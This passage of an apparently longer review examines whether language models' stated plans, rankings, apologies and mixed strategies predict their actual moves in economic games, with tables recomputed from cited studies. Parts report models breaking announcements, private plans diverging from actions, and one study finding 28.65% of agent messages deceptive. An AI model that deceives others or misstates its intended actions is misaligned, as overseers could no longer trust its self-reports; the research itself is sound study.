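The exception for the 8B model isn't evidence that smaller models forecast better. Its error could be steady but high, or the steadiness may only reflect the model repeating the same move, and the researchers didn't compare the forecasts with a constant guess. The two Llama models allow a comparison of sizes within one family, but the trend in error over rounds doesn't show which one forecasts more accurately.

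### Beliefs about which personas would send more

The same researchers also had each model play the role of 50 personas in a single-round version of the game. In separate prompts, for each of nine attributes, the model either ranked groups (such as four age groups) by how trusting it expected their members to be or estimated how many dollars they would send. The researchers then compared each ranking with the average amounts that the personas had sent. The table shows the median correlation across the nine attributes, where 1 means that the order was the same and −1 that it was reversed.

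| Question | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank groups by trust, without mention of the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Rank groups by trust, with the game's rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Estimate the dollars each group would send | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The larger Llama was slightly ahead on one question, well ahead on another and well behind on the third. It was steadier, but the figures don't establish that it was more accurate, because the rankings are coarse. Citizenship has only two values, so its correlation must be 1 or −1, and a random guess would be right half the time. For age, adding the game's rules to the question moved the 70B model's correlation from −1.00 to 0.80. In another check, with stakes of $44 and $100, the 8B model's average correlations were between 0.82 and 0.96 and the 70B model's were 0.64. However, the paper is inconsistent about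 whether this check compares the beliefs with the models' play or with people's.

Size had a clearer effect on the second measure, the share of variation in amounts sent that an attribute explains. The median gap between the share implied by a model's answers and the share found in its play was 0.01 to 0.03 for the 70B model, depending on the question, and 0.09 to 0.21 for the 8B model. But all three models greatly overestimated the role of personality when they estimated dollar amounts, each with a gap of more than 0.5 for openness to experience.

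None of these answers is strictly a self-prediction. The ranking prompts tell the model to act as a researcher studying trust among people. If a model associates openness with trust, it may both rank open people higher and play more generously with them, without using any information about its own behavior.

The researchers then put each model's own rankings into the prompt before it played. The correlation between the rankings and the play rose from 0.50 to 0.80 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 in Llama 3.1 8B, so the smaller Llama gained more. In Gemma it fell from 0.40 to about 0. The researchers also tried slightly altered rankings, which still correlated at 0.80 with the originals. The correlation between these altered rankings and the play was only 0.30 in the 70B model and −0.14 in the 8B model. Context priming alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the Llama gains, since a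 model that simply followed the rankings in its prompt should have followed the altered ones too. However, when the rankings were altered more heavily, the correlation in the 8B model went back up to 0.40, which suggests that chance plays a large part in these figures.

Mannekote and colleagues conjecture that reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 would be more consistent, because reasoning over several steps could help a model apply its stated beliefs when it acts, but they didn't test any. Longer reasoning might well help if the mismatches come from hasty answers. It would help less if they come from differences between the prompts, since a model could reason carefully about each prompt and still reach two different decisions.

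### Private plans and the moves that followed

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the more recent models GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model played six games in groups of five copies, for ten rounds at a time. In each round, every copy wrote a private plan that named its intended action, made a public announcement, and chose its final action after reading the other announcements. Each combination of model and game produced 1,000 sequences of plan, announcement and action.

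The private plan is the closest thing here to a self-prediction. The announcement doesn't count as one because a model can use it to mislead the other players. In the diner's dilemma, for example, five diners split the bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. A diner always does better by ordering the expensive dish, because the others cover four fifths of the extra cost, but all five do worse if everyone orders it than if everyone orders the cheap one. GPT-5.2 kept 3% of its announcements, but its order matched its private plan 99.9% of the time.

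Announcements can also become more accurate with experience. In the public-goods game, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the last, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 100% to 8%. Llama 4 Maverick still broke 90% in the last round.

Shi and colleagues don't report how often the plan matched the move, but this can be calculated from their figures for the games with two actions. In these games, the plan and the move agree if both match the announcement or both differ from it. Calculating the accuracy of always guessing the same move takes another step, because the paper gives the average and spread of payoffs but not the frequency of each move.

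Take the volunteer's dilemma. A player who volunteers earns 0. One who declines earns 1 if somebody else volunteers and −5 if nobody does. Let x be the share of cases in which GPT-5.2 declined and earned 1, and y the share in which it declined and lost 5. Its average payoff was −0.73 with a standard deviation of 2.52, so

x − 5y = −0.73 and x + 25y = 2.52² + 0.73² ≈ 6.88.

The solution is x ≈ 0.54 and y ≈ 0.25. GPT-5.2 therefore declined in about 79% of cases, so the forecast "I will decline" would have been right about 79% of the time. The same method works for the El Farol bar game, in which going out earns 10 if fewer than half of the players go and −5 otherwise, and staying home earns 0.

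| Game and model | Announcement matched move | Private plan matched move | Constant guess right | Skill of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 3% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.00 |
| Diner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 | 73% | 99.5% | over 99% | 0.00 |
| Diner's dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 99.4% | over 99% | 0.00 |
| El Farol, GPT-5.2 | 51% | 62% | 58% | +0.04 |
| El Farol, Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 68% | 53% | +0.15 |
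| El Farol, Llama 4 Maverick | 1% | 100% | 99.9% | 0.00 |
| Volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 71% | 54% | 79% | −0.26 |
| Volunteer's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 | 38% | 64% | 73% | −0.09 |
| Volunteer's dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 91% | 72% | +0.19 |

The near-perfect matches all come from models that made the same move nearly every time. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Claude ordered the expensive dish, while Llama ordered the cheap one. In El Farol, Llama stayed home in about 999 of 1,000 cases, usually after announcing that it would go.

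The plans were much less reliable where moves varied more. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2's move differed from its plan in 46% of cases. It volunteered in only 21%, so in at least a quarter of all cases it must have planned to volunteer and then declined. Its public announcement predicted its move better than its private plan did, probably because most copies had read some of the other announcements before making their own.

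The mismatches may come from models reacting to the other players' announcements, which came after the plan. In the diner's dilemma, the expensive dish pays more whatever the others do, so a selfish player has no reason to revise its plan. In the volunteer's dilemma and El Farol, the best move depends on what the others do, and the planning prompt asked each model how it would react to their announcements. A model that plans to volunteer unless someone else does can follow its plan and still not volunteer, but comparing only the named action with the move counts this as an error. A fairer test would show the model a particular set of announcements and ask for its move.

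The prompt also repeated the model's private plan to it before the final choice, so the plan and the move may agree because of context priming, as with the stated intentions about sycophancy. The experiment has no version without the reminder, so it can't show whether the plan only predicted the move or also helped cause it.

In the three games with numerical moves, the plan, the announcement and the move can all differ, so the published figures give only a range for how often moves matched plans. In the public-goods game, Claude's contribution matched its plan in 77% to 96% of cases. Its payoffs imply that it gave almost nothing in the first two rounds and about 2 of its 5 tokens on average in the last, so its plans probably changed along with its contributions. In a fishing game in which the lake collapses if the group catches too much, GPT-5.2's catch matched its plan in at most 61% of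 cases. In the weakest-link game, where the lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward, Claude planned, announced and chose the maximum effort every time, so the perfect match between its plans and moves is not evidence of skill at prediction.

Averaged over all six games, moves matched plans at most 77% of the time for GPT-5.2, 85% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95% for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama is the only one of the three that isn't a reasoning model, so these results don't support the conjecture that reasoning models follow their stated plans more consistently. They don't refute it either, because the models come from three companies, the researchers didn't vary the reasoning settings, and much of Llama's lead comes from its uniform play in El Farol.

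In a companion experiment, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in one-shot versions of the six games. The models included GPT-5, its mini and nano versions, and two sizes of Qwen3. On average, the nine models broke their public promises in 56.6% of scenarios. But the experimenters had assigned the promises, so breaking one doesn't mean that a model mispredicted its own move.

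The prompt can also make announcements less honest, because asking for a private plan and a separate public announcement may suggest that the two should differ. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues therefore placed GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation with free conversation and no mention of deception or strategy. Even among agents whose goals were fully aligned, 28.65% of messages were deceptive. Public statements therefore appear to be unreliable forecasts even without such a prompt.

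### Apologies and promises to cooperate

Apologies sometimes include a statement about the next move. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied apologies in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same model, using Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. The researchers specified how the previous round had ended. Each copy decided whether to send an apology of up to 30 words and gave a reason. A second prompt then showed it both messages and asked it to choose Option A (defect) or Option B (cooperate) as its next move.

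Some of the messages work as self-predictions. In one exchange, Gemini promised to choose Option B in the next round and did so. In another, Mistral proposed cooperating to a copy of itself, and then both defected. The researchers chose these exchanges as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often models do what they say they will.

Two of the exchanges with Claude show that statements like this can be hard to score. In one, a copy suggested that both should "cooperate with OptionA", and both then chose Option A. The copy predicted its move correctly but mislabeled it as cooperation, so the score depends on whether the statement is judged by the option or the label. In the other exchange, one copy proposed that both choose Option B and its partner proposed that both choose Option A. Each then played the option the other had proposed, so both predictions failed, quite possibly because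 each copy had read the other's message before moving.

In the full set of apologies, the researchers found that a copy that apologized after defecting against a cooperating partner cooperated next in 96% of cases with GPT-5.5, 99% with Gemini, 73% with Claude and 48% with Mistral. Treating every apology as a promise to cooperate would therefore predict the next move very well for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. But these two apologized almost every time they had defected, so the apology adds nothing to a constant guess that they will cooperate.

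Claude's apologies were more informative. After defecting against a cooperator, it cooperated 73% of the time when it apologized and 41% when it didn't. After cooperating with a defector, it cooperated less often when it apologized (48%) than when it didn't (68%). Mistral's apologies were misleading after mutual defection, since it cooperated 49% of the time when it apologized and 94% when it didn't. An observer who knew this could use the apologies to predict Mistral's moves, but only by treating them as a sign of defection.

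The stated reasons were no more reliable. When the stated reason after mutual defection was to repair trust, both copies of GPT-5.5 or Gemini cooperated almost every time, and both copies of Claude did so about 80% of the time. Both copies of Mistral cooperated in roughly two fifths of cases and both defected in roughly another two fifths.

In a second experiment, a copy could back up its apology by taking on some of the other's penalty points. Taking on points did not always lead to cooperation, though it might be expected to show a firmer intention to cooperate. After exploiting a partner, GPT-5.5 and Gemini cooperated every time they took on points. Claude took on points in 14 of 30 such cases and then cooperated in only 5 of those 14. After mutual defection, Mistral took on points in all 30 cases and then defected in 21.

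## How scale and reasoning training change the moves themselves

Scale and reasoning training could raise agreement between a model's predictions and its moves just by making the moves more uniform. Early reasoning models cooperated less than their non-reasoning counterparts, but less cooperative play isn't necessarily more uniform. For example, a model that goes from cooperating nearly always to cooperating a fifth of the time becomes harder to predict.

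The noise floor is r(1 − r), where r is the rate of a given move. It rises from 0.04 to 0.16 when cooperation falls from 96% to 20%, then drops to 0.03 if cooperation falls further to 3%.

### Early reasoning models in one-shot games

Besides the prisoner's dilemma, Li and Shirado ran each of their eight models 100 times in a public-goods game and two punishment games. In the second-party game, a model is told that it gave 50 points to a partner who gave nothing, and it can spend 6 points to take 30 from that partner. In the third-party game, it is told that one participant took points from another, and it can spend 6 points to punish the taker. The reasoning models all date from late 2024 or early 2025.

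| Game | Models compared | Ordinary model contributed or punished | r(1 − r) | Reasoning model contributed or punished | r(1 − r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | GPT-4o, o1 | 96% | 0.038 | 20% | 0.160 |
| Public goods | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 100% | 0 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Public goods | DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 23% | 0.177 | 0% | 0 |
| Public goods | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 99% | 0.010 | 93% | 0.065 |
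| Second-party punishment | GPT-4o, o1 | 13% | 0.113 | 4% | 0.038 |
| Second-party punishment | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 100% | 0 | 74% | 0.192 |
| Second-party punishment | DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 90% | 0.090 | 79% | 0.166 |
| Third-party punishment | GPT-4o, o1 | 98% | 0.020 | 59% | 0.242 |
| Third-party punishment | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 100% | 0 | 81% | 0.154 |
| Third-party punishment | DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 95% | 0.048 | 100% | 0 |

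With the four pairs in the prisoner's dilemma, this makes 14 comparisons. The reasoning model cooperated less in all eight comparisons from the dilemma and the public-goods game, but it had the higher noise floor in nine of the 14 and the lower in five. Some of these differences are tiny, but in seven comparisons reasoning changed the accuracy of a constant guess by at least 10 points, and it made play less predictable in six of those. The exception was DeepSeek's public-goods game, where V3 contributed 23% of the time and R1 never did. Averaged over all 14 comparisons, a constant guess would have been right 95% of the time for the ordinary models and 88% for the reasoning models.

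The effect can differ between games for the same pair of models. o1 was less predictable than GPT-4o in the dilemma, the public-goods game and third-party punishment, but more predictable in second-party punishment, which GPT-4o rarely chose and o1 chose even less. Li and Shirado left every model at its default settings. These settings may have differed within each pair, which could explain some of the differences in randomness.

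The results for amounts are similarly mixed. In the ultimatum game, each model stated the lowest offer it would accept out of 100 points. The standard deviation of these answers rose from 12 to 14 points in the OpenAI pair and from 4 to 9 in the Gemini pair. In the DeepSeek pair, it fell from 12 points for V3 to 3 for R1, while the average minimum rose from 10 points to 22.

Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason before playing the public-goods game, which avoids comparing two differently trained models. They asked for a set number of reasoning steps followed by a decision, and repeated the request whenever the number of steps was wrong. With one step, GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time. Cooperation fell by about 60% with five or six steps, and the contribution rate was 33% with 15 steps. In a separate test, they showed the model its first answer and asked it to reflect and answer again,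 which cut contributions by 57.7%, to about 41 in 100 trials. The noise floor rose from 0.04 to 0.22 with 15 steps and to 0.24 with reflection.

Reasoning therefore made GPT-4o's nearly deterministic play closer to random, with no change in the model's parameters. The prediction "I would contribute" would have been right 96% of the time when GPT-4o chose immediately and 33% of the time when it chose after 15 reasoning steps. The content of the steps may matter as well as their number. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and one printed sequence ends with a step about ensuring self-interest.

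### Early reasoning models in repeated public-goods games

In a repeated game, a model's moves can also depend on the other players' moves. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four that played ten rounds, with 100 runs for each mix of models. Throughout the game, groups of only GPT-4o cooperated at a very high rate and groups of only o1 cooperated about 20% of the time. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started at 95% and o1 at 20%, but the difference shrank over the rounds and cooperation ended below 50%. GPT-4o's noise floor was under 0.05 at the start and must have risen substantially as its cooperation rate fell closer to 50%. A forecast that didn't account for the other players would have missed these changes.

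Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let models choose the rules they played under. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's project. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members. In one group, members also received 20 tokens that they could spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent gave another member 1 token or took 3 away.

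The researchers counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding. The table gives the noise floor for free-riding and for the choice of group.

| Model | Average contribution | Standard deviation | Free-rode | r(1 − r) | Chose the group with sanctions | r(1 − r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 1.3 | 0% | 0 | 98% | 0.015 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 1.7 | 0% | 0 | 98% | 0.024 |
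| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 2.4 | 0% | 0 | 59% | 0.242 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 2.8 | 0% | 0 | over 99% | 0.004 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 8.2 | 69% | 0.213 | 28% | 0.202 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 9.8 | 51% | 0.250 | 48% | 0.249 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 1.2 | 7% | 0.067 | 43% | 0.245 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 1.0 | 0% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 8.6 | 30% | 0.208 | 70% | 0.208 |

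The four ordinary models never free-rode, so the forecast "I would contribute more than 5 tokens" would always have been right for them. The same kind of forecast would have been right only about half the time for o1-preview, because it mostly gave nearly everything or nearly nothing. Its contributions averaged 9.2 out of 20, and their standard deviation was close to 10, which is about the maximum possible with that average.

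Comparing o3-mini at three effort settings shows the effect of reasoning most clearly, because nothing else differs. At low and medium effort, the model kept its contributions close to a fixed amount, often 10 tokens. At high effort, the standard deviation of its contributions was about eight times as large, and it free-rode in 30% of its decisions. However, o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview each had only one run because of the cost. The 105 decisions in a run are much weaker evidence than 105 separate games, because the seven agents respond to one another.

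Much of this variation may also be predictable from the situation. o1-mini chose the group with sanctions 28% of the time and contributed at least 15 tokens 24% of the time. The two figures were 48% and 44% for o1-preview, and 70% and 66% for o3-mini at high effort. The close match suggests that these models contributed heavily when sanctions were possible and free-rode when they weren't, though totals alone can't confirm it. In one printed explanation, o1-mini contributes nothing because the group can't enforce cooperation. If this pattern holds generally, "I would contribute only where others can punish me" would be a far better self-prediction than any single amount. o1-mini's contributions also fell over the rounds, eventually to zero, so its later moves were easier to predict than its overall noise floor implies.

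### Newer models and the influence of the partner

The results on early reasoning models don't describe all later ones. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers 25 models and 38 games. Ten of the games test cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public-goods games. Most of these ten games lasted ten rounds, and every model ran at a temperature of 1, so temperature differences can't explain the results. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. For 18 of the 25 models, the noise floor calculated from the overall rate was above 0.2.

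That figure combines different games, rounds and partners, so it makes the models look more random than they are. The data also include how often each model cooperated when its partner had just cooperated and when its partner had just defected. A forecaster who knows the partner's last move can predict the model's more common response to it. The last two columns compare this rule with a constant guess for all rounds after the first.

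| Model | Cooperated overall | r(1 − r) | After cooperation | After defection | Constant guess right | Rule right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 0.240 | 68.5% | 5.1% | 63% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | 39.3% | 0.239 | 67.9% | 3.7% | 64% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 0.204 | 54.0% | 11.1% | 72% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 26.5% | 0.195 | 50.1% | 6.6% | 75% | 75% |
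| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.0% | 0.214 | 54.8% | 8.8% | 70% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.6% | 0.232 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 63% | 63% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 0.015 | 2.1% | 1.0% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 0.246 | 77.5% | 2.8% | 53% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 0.204 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 68% | 94% |

Thinking mode barely changed how predictable Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash were. DeepSeek-R1 was less predictable than DeepSeek-V3, and the rule worked less well for R1 than for any of the other 24 models. Yet R1 defected in all 200 trials of Li and Shirado's one-shot dilemma and public-goods game. A model can evidently make the same move every time in a one-shot game and still be among the least predictable when the same kind of conflict continues over several rounds.

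GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 are both easy to predict, for different reasons. GPT-5 Nano almost always defects, so even perfect predictions of its moves would show almost no skill. Opus usually copies its partner's last move, and an accurate description of that habit would raise prediction accuracy from 68% to 94%, a skill of about 0.25.

The noise floor also depends on the round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10, so its noise floor fell from 0.25 to 0. Opus always cooperated in the first round but did so only 57% of the time in the last, so its noise floor rose from 0 to about 0.25. Asking both models only about the final move would make Gemini 3 Pro look much better than Opus at predicting itself, even if its prediction only repeated the textbook advice to defect when no rounds remain.

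Affonso, who ran the 25-model experiment, concludes that a model's provider explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. He relies mostly on comparisons of averages and ranges, without a formal test of variance. Based on the individual models' cooperation rates, provider accounts for about 40% of the variation, while random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.12. Cooperation rates among OpenAI's models alone range from 1.5% to 53.7%.

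Another problem with the reasoning comparison is that the study labels only three of the 25 models as thinking models, although others, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Pro, also normally reason before they answer. GPT-5 Mini cooperated 6.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%, with noise floors of 0.06 and 0.25. The wide range among reasoning models is good evidence that reasoning doesn't produce one style of play, regardless of exactly how much of the variation is explained by provider.

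Bin Tareaf's August 2026 comparison with human data found much more uniform play. Studies of the prisoner's dilemma report average human cooperation rates between 20% and 50%, and none of his 12 models fell in that range. Ten cooperated in at least 73% of rounds and two in 7% or fewer. The human range corresponds to noise floors of 0.16 to 0.25, although in people this partly reflects differences between individuals. The least uniform player was again the reasoning model, R1-Distill, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It was the only model with a noise floor in the human range, at 0.20. It also varied most from run to run, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, though it completed only 11 runs while the others completed 30.

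The choice of partners probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Bin Tareaf paired copies of the same model. If a model cooperates whenever its partner does, two copies that start by cooperating can keep cooperating for all ten rounds, and the model looks like an unconditional cooperator. Against partners that defect, the same model would often defect too. In the 25-model experiment, most of the models that played against both their own copies and other models cooperated no more with the other models than with their copies. Some of the near-deterministic play in Bin Tareaf's results may therefore come from the pairing rather than from the model.

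### Offers in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a model that offers almost nothing can be as consistent as one that offers almost half. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) varied the stakes from $10 to $10,000, whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the other player was a person or an AI. It kept up to 100 answers for each combination. The spreads below are calculated from the published standard errors and sample sizes. The last column shows the spread left after a regression on the stakes and the types of player.

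| Model | Average offer | Standard deviation of all offers | Left after accounting for the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33% | 19 points | 5 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 25 points | 8 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 12 points | 10 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 23 points | 9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 45 points | 17 points |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 21 points | 20 points |

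The remaining spread is an upper limit on how much the model's offers would vary for one fixed prompt, since the regression fits straight lines and misses some of the pattern. Even so, the two reasoning models differ clearly. The DeepSeek model's offers varied more overall but depended almost entirely on the situation, so a model with accurate information about that dependence could predict its own offers to within a few points. GPT-5 mini made low offers in most situations, and the situation explained little of the variation in them.

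GPT-5 mini was much more consistent as a responder. The lowest share it would accept averaged 0.2%, with a standard deviation of under 2 percentage points. So even within the ultimatum game, the effect of reasoning on predictability depends on the role.

Llama 3.3 70B's offers show how much the wording of a prediction question could matter. In the regression that includes the stakes and the player types, its estimated offer to another AI from a $10 pie was 92% when it played for itself and 20% when it advised a person. An experimenter who asked the model what someone should offer, then made it play for itself, would record a large prediction error that didn't come from randomness in its play.

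In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models with stakes from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees. They collected 150 answers for each combination of game, stake and starting wealth. DeepSeek-R1 offered 4% of the stake on average in the ultimatum game, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before every answer, offered 38%. GPT-5.1 offered 45%, and the human participants in the original experiment offered 19%. The instructions included the argument that the smallest offer earns the proposer the most if the responder accepts any positive amount, so the models can't have made generous offers because they missed it.

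When moves are shares of a stake and r is the average share offered, r(1 − r) is only an upper limit on the variance, reached when every offer is either nothing or the whole stake. The limit is 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their standard deviations can't exceed 20 and 49 percentage points. The actual variance can be far below the limit. In Li and Shirado's dictator game, GPT-4o's gifts were nearly identical, at about half the stake, and their variance was 0.0016 against a limit of 0.25. An average offer near zero therefore guarantees fairly uniform play, but we can tell almost nothing about uniformity from an average near half.

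DeepSeek-R1 itself was more uniform in the dictator game, where it almost always gave nothing, than in the ultimatum game, where its most common offer was 1 rupee but it often offered more. One printed reasoning trace for a 20-rupee stake starts with an offer of 1 rupee, moves to 5 to 8 because people reject insulting offers, and then drops to 4 because a lower offer might still succeed. Long reasoning about how a partner will respond can end at any of several amounts. In the dictator game the partner has no say, so there is much less to consider and the reasoning nearly always reaches the same answer.

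### Model size within families

The evidence on size is more limited, because most comparisons also change the model's generation or its opponents. For recent models, Bin Tareaf's Qwen3 results come closest to isolating size, since he kept thinking mode off for all four models. The dilemma rates given earlier correspond to noise floors of 0 for the 4B and 8B models, 0.13 for the 14B and 0.05 for the 32B. The two larger models' moves were somewhat less uniform, but the 14B's varied more than the 32B's.

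In the last round of the public-goods game, the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters contributed everything, the 14B model contributed half, and the 32B model contributed nothing. None of the four showed any measurable spread between runs, so the larger models made different moves but were just as predictable in that round. In the first round, the 32B model's contributions averaged 15% with a standard deviation of 17 points, while the smaller models' contributions still didn't vary.

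Only the 11–20 game showed a steady trend with size. In this game, two players each request between 11 and 20 points and receive what they request, and a player who asks for exactly one point less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Bin Tareaf measured how far each model's distribution of requests was from people's, as a fraction of the possible range. The distance fell from 0.64 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.58, 0.22 and then 0.06 for the largest. People's requests are spread over several numbers, so a model can't come that close by always making the same request, and models that play more like people are harder to predict with a constant guess.

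Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested the effect of size more systematically, using six sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. He ran a public-goods game under 360 combinations of size, temperature, numerical precision, instruction tuning and wording. The spread of first-round contributions increased with size, an effect five times its standard error, while the average contribution didn't clearly change. Higher temperature also increased the spread, as expected. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the average first contribution but had no detectable effect on the spread. The design separates the effects of size and temperature unusually well, but it covers only one model family, which predates the current reasoning models.

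The 25-model study adds two families of commercial models. Their parameter counts are not public, so the order below follows each company's product tiers. As before, the rule is the model's more common response to its partner's last move.

| Model, from smaller to larger tier | Cooperated overall | r(1 − r) | Constant guess right | Rule right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1% | 0.128 | 85% | 85% |
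| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | 0.237 | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 0.249 | 50% | 81% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 0.240 | 63% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 0.214 | 66% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4% | 0.208 | 67% | 92% |

The noise floor rises with size in the GPT-4.1 family and falls slightly in the Claude family, but the rule's advantage over the constant guess grows in both, from 0 to 13 to 30 points in the GPT-4.1 family and from 19 to 24 to 25 points in the Claude family. The larger models' moves depend more on what their partners do, so a larger model could earn a higher skill score than a smaller one even if both described their habits equally well. The size of this effect is uncertain because GPT-4.1, Sonnet and Opus played only against fixed strategies, once each, while the smaller models also played one another and repeated each pairing five times.

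## Models that state a mixed strategy and then do not play it

A mixed strategy is a plan that gives each move a probability. It is useful in games where an opponent can exploit a predictable player, such as matching pennies. In that game, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the other player wins if they differ. If the matcher always plays heads, an opponent who knows this plays tails and wins every time. The only plan an opponent can't exploit is to choose at random, with equal chances. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player who always defects loses nothing by being predictable.

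The right probabilities change when the prizes are unequal. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) used a version in which Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right. Row earns k times a base prize for Top and Left, twice the base prize for Bottom and Right, and the base prize otherwise. Column earns twice the base prize for Top and Right or Bottom and Left, and the base prize otherwise. If Column plays Left with probability q, Top earns Row an average of kq + (1 − q) base prizes and Bottom earns q + 2(1 − q). These are equal when q = 1/k. The same calculation for Column shows that Row must play Top half the time, whatever k is. The game is in equilibrium at these probabilities because neither player can gain by changing strategy.

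A model's statement that it "would play Top half the time" may therefore describe the correct strategy but not the model's actual moves.

### The right probability and the wrong frequency

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, gave five models a genetics problem that requires a random choice. A fragment of genetic material fits genes A and B equally well. Of the fragments already identified, 1,000 came from A and 1,500 from B, and the model has to assign the new one so that the final totals mirror the true ones. The model should choose A 40% of the time, since always choosing B would give B every ambiguous fragment. The models calculated 40% in their reasoning in all 100 runs, but they chose A close to 0% of the time. When the researchers changed the counts so that A's share was above 50%, the models almost always chose A.

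The same jump at 50% appeared when Yang and Zhang told eight models to answer "1" with a given probability. At a target of 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 replies, and raising its temperature to the maximum of 2 made almost no difference. The jump occurred even when a model strongly preferred one word. Gemini chose "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time when the target for "sun" was 50%, but never chose it when the target was 49%.

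Results in matching pennies were less regular. With prizes of $1.50 for heads and $1 for tails, the matcher should play heads 40% of the time. The models could again derive the right mix but didn't play it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 jumped at 50%, as before, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 followed more complicated patterns that were also wrong.

Yang and Zhang then retold nearly the same game as a contest between a startup and a dominant company, and the models became less likely to consider a mixed strategy. In one reply printed in the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons about what its rival will expect and how the rival will act on that expectation, then chooses a luxury product without calculating any probabilities.

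### Reasoning on and off in the same models

Foster tested three open models with reasoning on and off: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. He varied the temperature with reasoning off, but all comparisons of the two modes below use a temperature of 1, so temperature can't explain the differences. He also tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash with reasoning on. Each game had 12 versions that varied the letters naming the moves and the order in which the prompt listed them. The open models answered each version 40 times in separate conversations.

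With reasoning on, Gemma 4 played Top in all 40 replies for 65 of the 72 Row prompts in which k was 4 or 8. The other models also chose according to their own prize, though it should not have affected Row's play. At k = 8, all six models played Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time, close to the 96% of human players who chose it in the original experiment.

Without reasoning, the models' choices depended heavily on the order and labels of the moves. Gemma 4 chose the first-listed move in 78% of its replies. Qwen3.8 chose a move 29 percentage points less often when it was labeled J than when it was labeled F, and Nemotron chose a move 48 points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W.

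Gemma 4 was already close to deterministic before it reasoned. At k = 4 and a base prize of $100, it played Top every time the prompt listed Top first and never when the prompt listed it second. Overall, it played Top exactly 50% of the time, as the equilibrium requires, but it didn't mix its moves in any version of the prompt. The main effect of reasoning was to make its move depend on the prize instead of the listing order. For Qwen3.8 and Nemotron, reasoning also made the moves far more consistent.

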